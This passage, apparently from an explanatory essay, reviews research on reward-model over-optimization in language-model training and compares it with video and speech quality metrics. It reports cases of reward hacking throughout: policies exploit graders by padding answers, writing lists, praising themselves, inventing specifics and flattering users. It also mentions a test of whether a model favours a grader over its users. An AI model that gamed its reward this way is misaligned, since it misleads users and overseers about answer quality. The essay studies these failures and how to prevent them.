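The gold score is itself only the output of a fitted model. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, the small reward model picked "A sponge", the right answer, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. One riddle proves little about the averages, but a person would hardly have rated the pothole answer above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The experiment is good evidence about what happens when one model imitates another, but weaker evidence about where real users' satisfaction would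 peak.

### How many choices support how much drift

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted drift and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, no policy can gain more than

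σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit on the gain comes from the drift, K. Best-of-100 selection has a K of 3.6, so it can gain at most 2.69σ, and with a perfect judge it gains 2.51σ. The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to the prompt, a policy can't do better than the best of about 2pM answers, so drift beyond log(pM) adds no further gain.

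The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gain that selection could reach grew roughly with √log M. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, √log M and log M fit almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), but the data rule out much faster growth, such as √M (0.803).

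The law describes the highest gain available but not the fall after it. The ideal proxy in the proof is right on average about whatever it selects, so optimizing it further neither helps nor hurts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human choices and with trained policies to future work.

### When a drift penalty permits anything

Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. An error X has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, e^(−tx), as x grows.

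Suppose that an answer from the starting model has an error above x with probability 1/x². A new policy copies the starting model 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time it gives an answer with an error above 1,000, which the starting model does once in a million answers. This adds about 10 points or more to the average reward, for a drift of only

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

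A second policy gives an answer with an error above a million only once in 100,000 answers. It gains at least as much reward, with a drift of about 0.00015 nats. With ever larger and rarer errors, the drift goes to zero while the reward stays as high as one likes, and nearly all the answers are exactly as good as before. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first policy would have a drift of about 5,000 nats, which any sensible penalty would rule out.

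Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's error has a heavy tail and real worth doesn't, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift from the starting model, yet are no better than it. They also prove that if error and real worth are independent and both have light tails, and real worth has no upper limit, then real worth grows without bound as the penalty on drift gets weaker.

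The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both grow. They also examined the scores of two open reward models, which mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings of text found none that would raise the score enough to justify the drift. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points with 13 nats of drift. So heavy tails probably don't explain the failures seen so far. The light-tailed guarantee is also shaky, because in practice errors depend on the quality of the answer.

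A reward with a fixed maximum prevents this failure, but not ordinary exploitation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a bad answer, which has the highest reward, 2% of the time. Suppose the bad answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the best answer's. With a β of 0.1, the policy that maximizes J gives the bad answer about a ninth as often as the best one. With a β of 0.01, it gives the bad answer about 900 times as often as the best one.

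### Five reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust any answer they disagree on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model on the same labels, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

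Suppose the five models score one answer 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another answer 1.5. The mean favours the first answer, 1.6 to 1.5, because of a single enthusiastic model. The minimum favours the second, 1.5 to 1. So does the third rule, since the first answer's variance is 1.44 and subtracting half of it leaves 0.88. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula,

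r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the models. A very large β gives the mean, a very small one gives the minimum, and in between r̃ is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Coste and colleagues used Gao's setup but flipped a quarter of the labels at random, because real annotators often disagree. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no over-optimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced the real gains.

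Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real annotators' choices and got less encouraging results. For each task and size, they built 25 reward models from five language models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out choices, but when two built from different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Using an ensemble helped, as a separate model rated the ensemble's chosen summaries above the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model's.

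But the ensemble didn't prevent errors that its members shared. Policies trained to be helpful began to write about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the answers annotators had preferred and those they had rejected. In a second task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Variance among the models doesn't reveal these errors, because the models agree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a larger ensemble cancels independent errors but converges on whatever bias its members share.

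The two studies probably differ in an important way, because randomly flipped labels have no pattern for a policy to exploit, while reward models built from similar language models may all extrapolate toward lists. The four speech predictors whose scores Ochiai and colleagues raised together failed in much the same way as such reward models.

Newer methods estimate a reward's uncertainty more carefully, and *RewardUQ* (2026) compares many of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives unreliable rewards less influence on each update and reports less exploitation. These methods should help most where labels are scarce.

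### New labels for new answers

Developers can also collect labels on the tuned policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k rounds by assuming that each round follows the same curve from the beginning. The predicted gain is then d(a − b log d + b log k), and its maximum over d is k times the single-round peak.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds, again with a larger model supplying the labels. Over-optimization shrank but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds. Some of their versions restarted from the original policy each round, so this isn't an exact test of the formula, but the assumption that rounds simply add up looks much too optimistic.

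Pooling the labels from every round worked far better than using only the latest. MetricGAN+, a speech enhancer, likewise scored higher on PESQ when the model that imitates PESQ kept training on old outputs. Restarting from the original policy was the safest choice, because a policy that had already over-optimized often failed to recover.

A random sample of answers can also be labeled during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares such audits, in which a policy is fined for an answer that didn't deserve its reward. Frequent mild audits raised answer quality, as scored by a judge model, while rare severe ones with the same expected fine barely did. A policy that responded only to the expected fine would treat the two alike. The difference may arise because a rare fine, however large, appears in few training examples. A length penalty and an ensemble of reward models from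 different families both did worse than no audit.

### Graders that follow written criteria

Many reward models now write out a judgment instead of returning only a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies these models and distinguishes their accuracy on a fixed test from the quality of the policies trained with them. In one common design, the developer writes a rubric of weighted criteria for each prompt, a language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met.

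Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on medical and science questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models checked the grading. In the table, a wrong credit is a criterion that the training grader had just begun to credit but that all three checkers rejected.

| Grader | Subject | Agreement with checkers before training | Wrong share of new credits |
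|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19 to 28% |

The graders typically credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, mentioned the right topic without making the required claim, or left the reader to infer the claim. With the weak grader, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

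Mahmoud and colleagues found an easily computed signal for when to stop training. They gave the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' score in every run, while the weak grader's score rose almost to the end. There were only four main runs. The signal also follows the checkers' view of the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

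The rubrics did miss some losses in quality. After medical training with the strong grader, three model judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, and under 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Similarly, the first version of VMAF had no feature for what processing adds. All the judges were models, though their verdicts on single criteria matched human experts' about as well as the experts' matched each other's.

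In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a grader to see how a policy finds them. They added half a point to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, much as Meta's chatbot picked up goodbyes from pleasant conversations. Once the policy found the feature, it usually increased its use of it by at least 40% within 100 steps.

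Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on a test of following instructions. Training without a planted bonus raised the score to 33.3, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that another language model grades, the self-praising policy scored higher than the one trained without a bonus, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grader also rewards self-praise.

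A simple countermeasure is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. But averaged over many steps, this method rewards nearly the same answers as the full rubric, so it may delay exploitation more than prevent it.

### What carries over from video and sound

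Media engineers have three advantages when they optimize a fitted score. They know some facts about viewers well enough to build them into the model, they can inspect the few quantities the score depends on, and they can easily ask people about the result.

A longer stall is never better, so Q+ could force its score never to rise with stall length. Few properties of open-ended text allow such a constraint. More length, detail or caution helps up to a point that depends on the question, which may be why a plain length penalty did badly. A false statement is nearly always bad, but a grader can only penalize the falsehoods it recognizes, so the penalty still favours well-hidden ones. Mathematics and programming are exceptions, because a checker or a set of tests can often settle whether the answer is right, and the developer then hardly needs a fitted model.

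Inspecting outputs carries over better to language models. Eisenstein and colleagues used simple counts to find lists and padding. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the company compared training answers with and without these words and found that one reward gave higher scores to the answers that contained them. The habit had also spread beyond that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 still showed the habit because its training had already begun.

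Mentions of goblins are easy to count once someone has noticed them, but an invented dosage in a medical answer looks like a correct one, and no short list of features would expose it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes policies that made up specifics to score well on one reward model and deflected questions to score well on another. Even in media, where the features are few, VMAF had been public for years before Li's memo explained why higher contrast raised its scores.

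Language models have a weaker counterpart to the listening test, in which people compare text from the tuned and untuned versions. The number of judgments needed isn't the main reason it is weaker, because that number is the same for text and sound. If people prefer the untuned version 75% of the time, about 30 independent comparisons will usually reveal it, and if they prefer it 55% of the time, it takes nearly 800. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to get more from such judgments by using repeated ratings to predict how much people will gain when a developer optimizes a score.

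People's judgments of text are harder to trust than their judgments of speech quality. Ten experts could hear within seconds that the PESQetarian's speech was bad, and their dislike was conclusive because the speech was meant to please listeners. A reader of a medical answer may need an hour and medical training to discover that it is wrong, and may prefer it because it is wrong, as users at first seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o. Asking people is therefore a sound test of a text's tone, clarity and usefulness for tasks they understand, but a poor test of its truth.

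The optimizers differ too. A bitrate controller chooses among six rungs and a speech mask can only turn sound down, which limited the damage in both cases. A language policy can write anything and, unlike a video encoder, may also have learned from its training data what graders tend to reward. In a test OpenAI developed for this, researchers train a model on documents about a grader that rewards one thing and a user or developer who wants the opposite, then check which of them its answers favour. Gao and colleagues expected their curves not to hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

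The case for applying the lesson to language models is that the same failures recur despite these differences. Eisenstein's 25 reward models were equally accurate until someone optimized against them, just as default VMAF and NEG were equally accurate on ordinary clips. Ensembles missed errors that their members shared in both speech and text, and new labels reduced the problem in streaming and text but didn't eliminate it. Duanmu's rule of optimizing first and then asking people about the result doesn't depend on knowing about stalls or spectrograms, so it should apply to language models as well as video players. The specific repairs mostly don't transfer. Capping a gain or forcing a score to fall with stall time works because an engineer knows the direction of the error, which is usually what a developer is still trying to find out about a medical answer.
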